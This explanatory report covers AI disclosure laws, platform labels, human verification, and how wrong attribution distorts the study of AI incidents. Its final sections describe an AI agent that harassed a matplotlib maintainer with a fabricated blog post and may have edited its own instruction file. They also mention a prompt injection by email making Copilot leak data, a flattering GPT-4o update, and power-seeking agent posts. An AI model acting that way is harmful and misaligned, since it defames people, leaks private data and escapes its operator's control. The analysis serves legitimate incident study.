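South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to tell users that a service uses generative AI and to label its output. The Act applies to companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, so a person who uses a chatbot and posts the result has no duty under it. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

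India's February 2026 rules require large social media platforms to ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers with technical measures, and label those that are. But the rules' definition of synthetic content covers only audio and visual material, so these duties do not apply to text-only forums.

Unlike California's law, the disclosure rules in Maine and Utah do not depend on intent. Maine requires a business to disclose a chatbot if a reasonable consumer could mistake it for a person. Utah generally requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it when the customer clearly asks. Both laws concern trade, so neither would apply to an agent that argues about politics for its owner's amusement.

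### Four cases

The table below shows how the main rules would apply to four posters on a public forum if each acted after the EU's deadlines and the forum had users in the places the rules cover.

| Case | European Union | California and US federal rules | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person posts AI text as their own | No breach | No breach | Breaks the duty to declare AI content |
| A company runs an undisclosed bot | Breaks the duty to tell people if the company is the bot's provider. If it is only a deployer, it may break a labelling duty | Breaks the bot law if it knowingly deceives people to win sales or votes, and the FTC rule if it posts fake reviews | Breaks the duty to declare AI content |
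| A hobbyist's agent argues in a forum | The provider is in breach if it did not design the agent to disclose itself. The hobbyist is probably exempt | No breach, unless the aim is to deceive people for a sale or a vote | The hobbyist breaks the duty to declare AI content |
| A person poses as an AI agent | No breach | No breach | Possible breach if the person maliciously forges an AI label |

The company may also break EU consumer law, which forbids traders from posing as consumers or submitting false reviews. The ban applies whether or not AI wrote the posts, so a regulator would only have to show that the company was behind the account.

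The hobbyist's position in the EU is the least certain. The exemption for personal use covers only the duties of deployers, and a private individual can also be a provider. Someone who runs a finished product at home is a deployer, so they are exempt. But connecting a model to a program such as OpenClaw, writing its instructions and letting it run arguably counts as developing an AI system and putting it into service, which would make the hobbyist a provider. Free and open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, although their separate components are. Read literally, these rules could give a teenager with an agent some of the same duties as a large company. The Commission's examples of providers are all companies and other organisations, so regulators will probably focus on those first.

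No law in the table was written to address the fourth case, in which people pose as AI. Article 50 protects people who might mistake an AI for a human, whereas the people who typed posts for Moltbook were mistaken for AI. General fraud laws still apply if someone loses money, and US prosecutors used them against the founder of the shopping app Nate.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have done little to enforce Article 50, which began to apply only recently, and none is known to have fined anyone under it. On 1 September 2026, the Commission sent its first information requests under new AI Act powers to more than 30 companies. The requests concerned safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

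National authorities will handle most of the enforcement, and some are barely set up. Poland's authority, which 凤凰网 describes as the EU's first, began operating on 28 October. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and for AI built into the largest platforms. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a forum's moderators could report a product that lets its agents pose as people.

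California's bot law has been in force for more than seven years with little visible enforcement. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about its review rule. That month it also withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of producing detailed reviews with no basis in what users had typed, because it had come to see the order as an unjustified burden on AI. The two decisions suggest that the agency would rather pursue businesses that use fake reviews than companies whose tools can write them.

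Chinese authorities have been more active, running campaigns in which platforms remove unlabelled AI content and penalise the accounts that post it. These campaigns show that a state can impose a labelling duty on users, but counting the removed posts would not reveal how many unlabelled ones remain.

### Should the duties be wider?

The three main ways lawmakers could extend disclosure laws are to cover everything an agent does, every automated account, or every person who posts AI text. The arguments for each are different.

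*Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act* argues that labeling should cover AI agents' actions. People can mistake an agent's likes and shares for human opinion just as easily as its comments. The paper contends that Article 50 probably already requires labels on agents' web requests and browser actions, and that providers could add them as metadata. But the European Commission's later guidelines exclude from the marking duty any web request or browser action that people do not perceive directly.

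That leaves a gap, because automated votes helped destroy trust in Digg. Readers see only the vote total, so labeling each vote would help them little, but it would let the platform exclude agents' votes. The paper also warns that labels may stop being informative if most online activity comes from AI.

A broader law could require every automated account to disclose that it is automated, without California's conditions about sales and votes. The main objection to such a law is practical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early version of California's bill that would have made platforms investigate accounts reported as bots. People could have reported opponents in bad faith, and anonymous users would have had to prove they were human, perhaps by giving up their names. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political speech in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections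 Commission* (1995), when it struck down a ban on unsigned campaign leaflets.

Requiring everyone who posts AI text to disclose it would face the strongest objections. It would make people attach a statement to their own opinions, which US courts view with suspicion. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes that required labels even on parody. The required label would have filled the screen in one plaintiff's video. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much AI help counts. If polishing counted, the requirement would fall most heavily on people writing in a second language, who would have to choose between adding a label that lowers readers' trust and breaking the law.

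Such a duty would also be very hard to enforce. Most violations of the ICML conference's ban on AI use by reviewers went undetected, although the ban seems to have reduced that use. But a stranger on Reddit has much less to lose than a reviewer with a professional reputation to protect. China can apply its duty to individuals partly because its platforms must verify users' real identities, a requirement that few supporters of disclosure elsewhere would accept.

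The case for wider disclosure duties is strongest for automated accounts, whose supposed speakers may not exist, and weakest for people who had AI help with their writing. Lawmakers could cover many automated accounts without revealing anyone's identity by prohibiting AI products from denying that they are AI when someone sincerely asks. A regulator could test compliance by buying a product, telling it to pose as a German engineer and asking whether it is human. This test would not cover operators who run modified open-weight models on their own machines.

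## What do platforms require, and do labels work?

Most disclosure laws do not apply to a private person who posts AI text, but a website's own rules can. Some rules cover accounts and depend on whether a person or a program is posting. Others cover content, mostly realistic images and audio. Volunteer communities such as Wikipedia tend to regulate what contributors do, for example by requiring them to check or understand what they submit.

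### Reddit's rules for accounts

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a policy under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land (2026) divides it into four parts: labels for permitted automation, removal of harmful bots, checks that suspicious accounts are run by humans, and easier ways to report bots.

Reddit gives an [App] label to developers who register their software and to accounts it has identified as automated. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that since 31 March the label has appeared on apps' profiles instead of their posts. A reader who never opens the profile could miss it, as many people apparently did with the AI influencer Mia Zelu.

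The [App] label also doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote a particular comment. A moderator who uses a script for repetitive chores could get the label even if they type every comment themselves. Reddit therefore encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use.

Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts. PPC Land corrected its article to say that this is a long-standing average, so it does not show that Reddit became stricter in March. The figure also does not show how many bots Reddit misses.

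The human check applies to accounts that show signs of automation, such as unusually fast posting (Shopifreaks, *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts*, 2026). Likely targets include unregistered web agents, which browse the site as a user would. Huffman said the checks would be rare and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit also plans to consider comments in which users call someone a bot. Some users worried that people would make such accusations to silence unpopular opinions, and Huffman's post described no specific safeguard against this.

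Reddit has no site-wide rule against people posting AI-written text. In Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit CEO Steve Huffman calls AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". Each community sets its own standard, so r/changemyview can ban undisclosed AI text while another community welcomes it.

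This division is reasonable because Reddit can see how an account behaves, while short comments contain little text for a detector to analyze. But it leaves the harder job to volunteers, who have less data than the company. The policy also might not have stopped the University of Zurich's experiment, since the researchers reviewed each comment and could have completed a human check themselves.

### Rules for pictures, sound and AI personas

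Under Instagram's rule of 31 August 2026, accounts built around a person who does not exist must carry the label "AI-generated profile" (Lacsina, 2026, *Instagram cracks down on AI influencers pretending to be real people*). Instagram may stop recommending posts from unlabelled accounts to people who do not already follow them. The label appears on the profile and beside any post that has no AI label of its own. Real people who use AI to edit a photograph or improve a caption do not need the label.

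On 2 December, Facebook and Instagram applied a similar penalty to individual posts. AI-generated images, video and audio need a label if viewers could reasonably mistake them for real recordings, but cartoons and minimal edits are exempt. The main addition to the labelling requirement was photorealistic still images, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). An earlier help page from Meta, which owns both platforms, said images needed no label.

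When the company detects an undisclosed post, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can add the label or request a review. Repeated failures to disclose lead to restrictions on the whole profile or Page (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Instagram acknowledges that its systems "may not always get this right" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

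Creators may not find the review much help. Instagram uses a tool called Account Status to tell users about restrictions and take appeals. In a study publicised by the London School of Economics, some pole-dancing creators called the tool opaque and ineffective.

X is testing labels that its software applies automatically. The company's head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples in November 2026. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the labels describe how a post used AI and why the system flagged it. That gives a wrongly flagged creator something specific to dispute, and X can use the replies to train its system. But the creator would have to notice the label first, and by then some readers would have seen it.

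Most of these rules do not cover text. A Facebook user must label a realistic AI-generated photograph of a flood, but the December rule does not require a label on an AI-written eyewitness account of the same flood. TikTok also exempts scripts, captions and hashtags (Gupta, 2026, *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*).

LinkedIn and Substack have measures for AI-generated text. In July, LinkedIn added a button for reporting that a post "seems like AI slop". LinkedIn's software also recommends such posts less, according to *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (Compare the Cloud, 2026). The same month, Substack gave readers a scanner built on the detector Pangram. *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (McPhee, 2026) explains that the scanner estimates the percentage of AI text in any post published since 21 July. *Substack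 now lets you check if a post was written by AI* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that writers can scan a draft before publishing and add a statement headed "How I make this".

| Platform | What the measure covers | Does it cover text? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Realistic AI images, video and audio, and accounts featuring an AI-generated person | No |
| TikTok | Realistic AI visuals and audio | No |
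| LinkedIn | Posts that readers or software judge to be AI slop | Yes |
| Substack | Posts that a reader chooses to scan | Yes, from 100 words |

*Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community* (Weinreich, 2026) mentions a 100-word minimum, which excludes the very short texts on which detectors make the most mistakes. But if Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of human posts, a writer with 200 posts written without AI should still expect about one false flag, which any reader could find and share.

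### How often do platforms apply their labels?

In October 2025, Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, tested whether five platforms labelled AI content as they had promised. It published 516 posts containing AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos.

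Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Indicator reports that Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 synthetic images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

The results depended heavily on which tool had made the file. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta AI that Instagram recognised. Meta's tool recorded the images' origin in a different kind of metadata from the content credentials that many other companies use. A platform that checks for only one kind will miss the other, even if nobody has tried to hide the file's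 origin.

Platforms sometimes remove the evidence that a video was made with AI. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, reporters uploaded an AI video with content credentials to several platforms, and none kept the credentials. Only YouTube gave any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

These tests used mainstream tools and left the evidence of AI generation in place, so they probably overstate how often platforms label material from people who want to deceive. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, audited ordinary posts in top search results and found labels on about half of TikTok's posts with AI imagery and 23% of Instagram's. The Instagram figure is uncertain because it comes from only 13 posts.

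All the audits predate the December rule, which gives creators a stronger reason to label their own posts. The strength of that incentive depends on the chance of getting caught. If a label reduced a post's audience by 10% and getting caught without one reduced it by 80%, creators would reach more people on average by leaving the label off whenever the chance of detection was below one in eight. Instagram labelled about one in seven of Indicator's images, only just above that threshold. The penalty for repeated failures makes leaving the label off riskier, but a creator caught once can recover by adding it.

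Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports how much content carries the company's AI label and how users interact with it. Outsiders can't use these figures alone to work out what share of AI content Meta labels, because they would also need to know how much AI content has no label.

### What communities ask of contributors

Forums and open-source projects have taken on the question that most large platforms avoid, which is what to do about AI-written text and code. Five of their rules compare as follows:

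| Community | May AI write the contribution? | May AI polish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | No, though editors may use it for translation under conditions | Yes, if the editor reviews the changes and the AI adds no content |
| Stack Overflow | No | No |
| Hacker News | No | No |
| Gentoo | No | No |
| LLVM | Yes, if a person reviews it and can answer for it | Yes, on the same terms |

Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline is meant to let editors use AI for help with prose but not for content. Enforcing that distinction requires knowing what an editor wrote before using AI, which other editors rarely do. An August 2025 rule avoids this problem by letting administrators quickly delete pages with signs that nobody checked the text, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to works that do not exist. Anyone can see these signs on the page, and a page that has them is bad regardless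 of who wrote it.

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's technical questions, banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release. Its moderators explained that the answers were often wrong but looked good and took almost no effort to produce. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing posts merely because they suspected AI use, arguing that these removals punished innocent people. Many moderators went on strike that June, and the two sides negotiated what evidence could justify a removal.

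Hacker News, a discussion site for people in technology, forbids both AI-generated and AI-edited comments to keep conversation between humans. This rule is simpler than Wikipedia's because nobody has to decide how much editing is too much. But it bars people who write in a second language from using AI to fix their grammar.

Open-source projects disagree most. In April 2024, Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools. Its council cited copyright, quality and ethical concerns. The copyright concern is about where the code came from, so it applies even to excellent AI code.

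LLVM, a collection of tools for turning source code into programs, lets contributors use AI but holds them fully accountable for the result. They must review everything before asking others to do so, label substantial AI content, and be able to answer questions about their work. The policy is meant to save maintainers' limited time, since a volunteer can need an afternoon to review a 1,000-line change that a model produced in minutes.

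LLVM's rule is easier to enforce than a ban because a reviewer can ask why the code works the way it does and reject it if the answer is poor. A good answer doesn't prove that a person understands the code. Someone can paste the question into a chatbot, and the agent behind Lena Brandt answered people on GitHub without help. Even then, the rule lets the project reject code that nobody can explain.

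### A cap that ignores authorship

A website can also limit how much each person submits without asking how they wrote it. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers share papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

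Enforcing the cap doesn't require an AI detector, so it can't lead to false accusations of using AI. But it restricts productive researchers who write every word themselves, and it still lets someone submit two worthless AI-generated papers a month. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, so a group of five could submit ten papers a month.

Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. The cap may still have slowed the increase, but a per-person limit cannot control the total if more people start submitting.

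A similar limit on a forum would stop an agent from posting thousands of comments through one account. It would do little against an operator who spreads a small number of comments over many accounts, as the Zurich researchers did. Such limits work much better when a site can also restrict how many accounts each person has, which is one purpose of human verification.

### What human verification proves

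Human verification is a check that a person is present behind an account, with or without learning who it is. Huffman describes Reddit's aim as finding out whether a human is using the site at that moment, "regardless of the tooling you're using", in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*. The available methods prove different things:

| Method | What a successful check supports | What it does not show |
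|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Somebody approved a login on a device | How many accounts that person has |
| Liveness check | A live person responded to the request | Whether that person runs the account |
| World ID | The credential's holder enrolled as a unique person | Whether the holder is the one using it now |
| Government ID | A document belongs to a named person | Whether that person writes the posts |

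A passkey is a secret cryptographic key kept on a phone or security device, or in a password manager. The website sends a random number, the user unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number. The website can check the signature without receiving the fingerprint or the key. This protects privacy, but PPC Land notes that passkeys only suggest, and don't prove, that a user is human. Software can imitate a passkey device unless the site requires certified hardware. One person can also verify many accounts, so one Zurich researcher could have verified all 34 accounts with the same fingerprint.

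X introduced liveness checks in October 2026. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that when an account's activity looks automated, X asks the user for a selfie video, or for Face ID or Touch ID on their phone. X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera. A wave reveals less about the user than a face does, but it also makes it harder for X to detect one person verifying dozens of accounts. A convincing AI-generated video could also fool any check that relies on a camera.

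World ID, which Reddit is considering, tries to ensure that each person enrols only once. A device called an Orb photographs the person's eyes and converts the pattern of the iris into a code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person receives a credential on their phone. They can later prove that they hold a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. A website can then refuse the same holder a second account without learning who they are.

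Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) described a general version of this idea in *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, would give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder would have a different pseudonym on every website, and the issuer and the websites couldn't link these pseudonyms even if they worked together. The proposal leaves open how the issuer would check that someone is a person, which could be through an iris scan, an official document or a meeting in person.

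With such a system, someone who wanted 100 personas on one forum would need credentials from 100 people. If people rented theirs out for $20 each, that would cost $2,000, which a marketing company might pay but a hobbyist probably would not. The system therefore targets the main advantage of an AI swarm, which is that one operator can look like many people.

No method of this kind shows who wrote a post. A verified person can paste in a chatbot's answer, lend the account to a friend, or complete the check and hand the account back to an agent. More frequent checks make it less convenient to let an agent run the account, but they don't stop pasting, because a real person is there to pass each check.

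A check helps less when the agent has an operator who wants it to pass. The operator of the Wikipedia agent TomWikiAssist, for example, could have completed a liveness check for it. Nobody had told AISI's agent to invent Lena Brandt, so that account would probably have failed the check because no one would have appeared on camera.

### Privacy and exclusion

Reddit users often write about things they would not say under their own names, including illegal conduct by their employers. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* (2026) argues that face scans threaten their pseudonymity, and quotes Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, who did not know how to "sell face-scanning to redditors". Several users said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks mandatory.

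Reddit replies that it wants to know whether a person is present without learning who they are. It prefers outside services that would not reveal a user's identity to Reddit or learn about the user's Reddit activity. It calls government ID the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option and plans to use it only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia. These protections are reasonable if the services work as described, but most users cannot check whether they do. A face scan is also harder to replace than a password if it leaks.

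Platforms can also mistake real people for bots. One user told Huffman that Instagram had flagged her account as a bot and had not restored it after she submitted videos of herself. If a platform checks 1% of 100 million human accounts and wrongly fails 1% of those it checks, it locks out 10,000 people. Checking fewer accounts lowers that number, but everyone wrongly locked out needs an appeal that works.

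Some people cannot complete a particular check because, for example, they lack a recent phone or an official document, live far from the nearest Orb, or have a disability that makes the camera test difficult. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers with different requirements, which would also stop any one government or company from deciding who counts as a person online.

But more issuers would make it easier for one person to collect several credentials. With five independent issuers, each person could hold five credentials, so 20 people could supply the 100 personas. That is still much better than unlimited accounts, and a forum that mainly wants to stop swarms can tolerate it, but one that counts votes might not.

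### Do labels change what readers believe?

In most experiments on AI labels, researchers show people the same text with different statements about its source. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw a label naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

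The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so people ignoring or doubting the labels cannot explain the result.

Other experiments have found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier research, describes one in which participants judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, participants thought less of an adviser they knew was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

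The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Someone can call an argument weak because a machine wrote it and still be persuaded by its facts. The 2025 study measured people's views before and after they read the argument, which is the better test of persuasion.

That explanation does not account for how labels affect perceived accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labelling a text as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. The study used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than a panel of volunteers. Half saw the text with the label and half saw it without. The two studies used different texts in different countries, so a label may matter more for a report of events than for an argument whose reasoning readers can assess themselves.

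It should matter even more for personal testimony, which is worthless as evidence if nobody lived through the events. The 2025 study tested only policy arguments, so it does not show that labels would have been useless on the Zurich comments.

A label's wording also affects how people respond to it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises work by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels describing how content was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. The warnings did more to discourage people from sharing those posts, while simply stating that a post was made with AI had little effect on what people intended to do with it.

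The same paper links scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to readers' assumption that AI did all the work. This is another reason for a label to specify what the AI did, as in "translated with AI", though the platform would have to rely on the poster to describe this accurately.

Experiments on live forums are rarer. In one reported in 2026, researchers gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that looked like either people or bots. Each award came with a reason, such as the recipient's logic or moral integrity, or a win in a random draw. The awards did not make users more active with either kind of account, and random-draw awards from bot-like accounts could make them less active. The awards did encourage users to communicate directly with one another.

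These users were hard to influence with an award, even when it seemed to come from a person. But an award is much simpler than a conversation, and the researchers warn that their result may not extend to AI that imitates conversation. The experiment is better evidence that readers notice what kind of account they are seeing than that labels protect them from arguments.

### Do unlabelled posts gain trust they have not earned?

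When only some items carry a label warning about their credibility, people find the unlabelled ones more believable. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after participants hear how the labelling works.

There is evidence that AI labels have a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. The labels also made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images and to doubt true claims illustrated with labeled images. Participants were using information about an image's origin to judge whether the claim was true.

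An older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that such comparisons matter most when readers expect a mixture of human and AI writing, which public forums usually contain. Participants read human-written Airbnb profiles presented as the work of people or AI. They trusted the supposedly AI-written ones less only if they believed they were seeing both kinds.

Readers can justifiably place some extra trust in an unlabelled post, but how much depends on the share of AI posts the platform catches. If 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of them, the rate in Indicator's first audit, about 133 remain among 933 unlabelled posts. The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated then falls from 20% to 14%. If the platform labelled 90% of them, the chance would fall to about 2%.

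The AI posts that go unlabeled are also unlikely to be a random sample, because people who want to hide their use of AI don't add the label, and they remove metadata or choose a tool that leaves no mark. A platform that relies on voluntary labels can therefore end up labeling its most candid users and making everyone else look more trustworthy.

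## How does wrong attribution distort the study of AI incidents?

AI incidents are events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. People study them to prevent more of them. An analyst has to establish what happened, which system acted, who instructed it and how closely a person directed it. A mistake on any of these points can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose an abusive post appears under an agent's name. If the model produced it unprompted, the developer may need to retrain the model. If the operator ordered the post, banning the operator will do more good. If a stranger posted it with a stolen key, as Moltbook's exposed database allowed, retraining the model would achieve nothing, and the platform has to secure its accounts.

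### How the cause determines the remedy

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation to look for three kinds of cause behind an incident. System factors, such as an agent's training and its developer's standing instructions, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are specific to the case and include the task, the tools and whatever the agent read. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling that information, such as overlooking a warning. The term "cognitive" does not imply that an agent has a mind like a person's.

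Most incidents have several causes, but some remedies address only one of them:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users | Change the training data or method |
| The developer's instructions | In May 2025 an altered prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to raise South African politics in unrelated chats | Correct the prompt and restrict who can edit it |
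| Hidden commands in something the agent read | A malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data | Filter what the agent reads and limit its access |
| The operator's orders | A commercial service used Claude to run more than 100 false personas | Ban the operator |
| A person using the agent's account | Anyone with a key could post as a Moltbook agent | Secure the accounts |

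Even a company with full access to its own model can have trouble finding the cause of an incident. OpenAI could say only that several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to produce the flattery. An outsider who has only an abusive post has much less evidence.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library slightly faster, and Shambaugh closed the request. The project requires each contribution to involve a person who understands the code. Shambaugh had also written up this task, including the solution, as practice for beginners.

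The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI, attributed his decision to insecurity and presented invented details as facts. In *12th February 2026*, Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to the post when its request was closed. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually when the commenters had followed a link straight to its blog.

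Shambaugh reports on The Shamblog that the agent's public GitHub activity continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is good evidence that software was doing the posting, since a person would have had to sleep, but the operator could have sent the agent an order at any time in the eight hours before the attack without leaving a public trace.

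The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement quoted on The Shamblog, they called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw and switched between models from several providers. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, schedule its own checks of GitHub and blog frequently. When the agent reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said their only response to the backlash was "you should act more professional". One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" left out by mistake.

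The operator also published SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The agent was also not to be an asshole or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game". The file contained no orders to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. But the agent was invited to edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared.

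Some of the story therefore rests on public records and some on the word of one anonymous person:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The account proposed code, then attacked Shambaugh | Public GitHub and blog records | Established |
| A model wrote the attack | Its style and the speed of the research and writing | Well supported |
| The operator neither ordered nor read it beforehand | The operator's statement, and a comment by the agent that guidance came afterwards | Unverified |
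| SOUL.md had this wording at the time | Copies from the operator and the agent, which match except for some missing lines | Unverified |
| Which model wrote the attack | None made public | Unknown |

The two copies of SOUL.md corroborate each other less than they seem to, because the operator controlled the agent and could have supplied both. The agent's comments are also unreliable. In one, it said its operator had given it guidance and also claimed to have deployed itself.

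### From a rogue agent to a careless operator

In his first post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this". He described the attack as the first known case outside a laboratory of this kind of misaligned behaviour, in which an AI departs from what people want of it. The security writer Bruce Schneier shared the story under the title *Malicious AI*. A reader, Daniel Feenberg, replied that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt.

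After the operator's statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. To support the last possibility, he cited Li's Moltbook study as attributing 54% of activity to people posing as bots, but the study's timing test can't establish that.

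Shambaugh still thought the agent had probably acted without orders, but he now attributed much more of its behaviour to the operator. If the behaviour had come mainly from the model, the model's developer would be the obvious party to fix it. But in his later account, the operator had given a combative agent a blog and told it not to ask before responding. Better supervision, or a version of OpenClaw that made agents get approval before publishing, might have prevented the attack.

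His 75% also combines two explanations, that the operator wrote the combative lines or that the agent added them while repeatedly editing its own file. Shambaugh suspects a mixture and gives no separate odds. A researcher studying whether agents' goals drift over time needs to tell the two apart, because only the agent's own edits would count as drift.

Shambaugh argues that the precise degree of autonomy matters little to most people, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. That is fair from the target's point of view, but less convincing for anyone trying to prevent or count such attacks. If a researcher collected 20 cases with the same odds of being autonomous and recorded them all as autonomous, about five entries would be wrong.

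### Counting power-seeking posts on Moltbook

Moltbook shows how much such errors can change a statistic. PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* reported that agents which sought power had disproportionate influence on the site. The group had examined the 1,000 most popular posts and flagged 93 as power-seeking. After Moltbook's security failures became known, it estimated who had written each post and published the results in *Humans on Moltbook*. About two-thirds of the 1,000 posts, and 54 of the 93, were probably by people:

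| | All popular posts | Probably by AI | Probably by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | about 333 | about 667 |
| Power-seeking posts | 93 | 39 | 54 |
| Share that was power-seeking | 9.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |

Correcting the attribution therefore cut the number of alarming AI posts by more than half but raised the rate per AI post by about a quarter. The count shows how much of this material agents produced, and the rate indicates how inclined they are to produce it. A headline that gave only one figure could make the correction look like good news or bad news.

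Both corrected figures depend on how PropensityLabs identified the authors. A language model's judgement of features such as style, structure and "emotional authenticity" made up 70% of each post's score. The other 30% came from statistics such as vocabulary diversity and variation in sentence length. PropensityLabs does not report testing the method on posts whose authors it knew. Language models can judge such material inconsistently. *About half of Moltbook posts show desire for self-improvement* (2026) withdrew the result in its title as uninterpretable after different models classified the posts very differently.

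Errors unrelated to a post's topic would make a real difference between agents and people look smaller. If the method mislabelled a random one in five AI posts and one in five human posts, the true count would be about 222 AI posts, 34 of them power-seeking. The true rates would be 15% for AI and 8% for people, which are further apart than the published rates.

Labeling errors that depend on a post's topic could create a false difference between AI and people, and there is reason to suspect such errors here. PropensityLabs treated AI jargon and posts about being an AI as signs of AI authorship. It judged one post likely to be AI partly because its message, "The swarm has arrived join the collective", suited an AI collective. A person posing as an agent would choose the same theme. If people had written nine of the 39 posts, the rates for AI and people would both be about 9.3%. Even with perfect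 labels, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the published one about 6% of the time.

PropensityLabs acknowledges that people could have posted AI-written text themselves or told their agents what to write. So the 39 posts are those that look machine-written, and some may reflect the owners' sense of humour more than the agents' behaviour.

### When AI output passes into the record as human

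The opposite error is harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to report an AI incident when a post seems to come from a person. For example, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the matplotlib attack that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. He explains on The Shamblog that his site blocks AI tools from reading it, and guesses that someone asked a chatbot for quotations and it made some up. Ars Technica admitted that the quotations were AI-generated and retracted the article.

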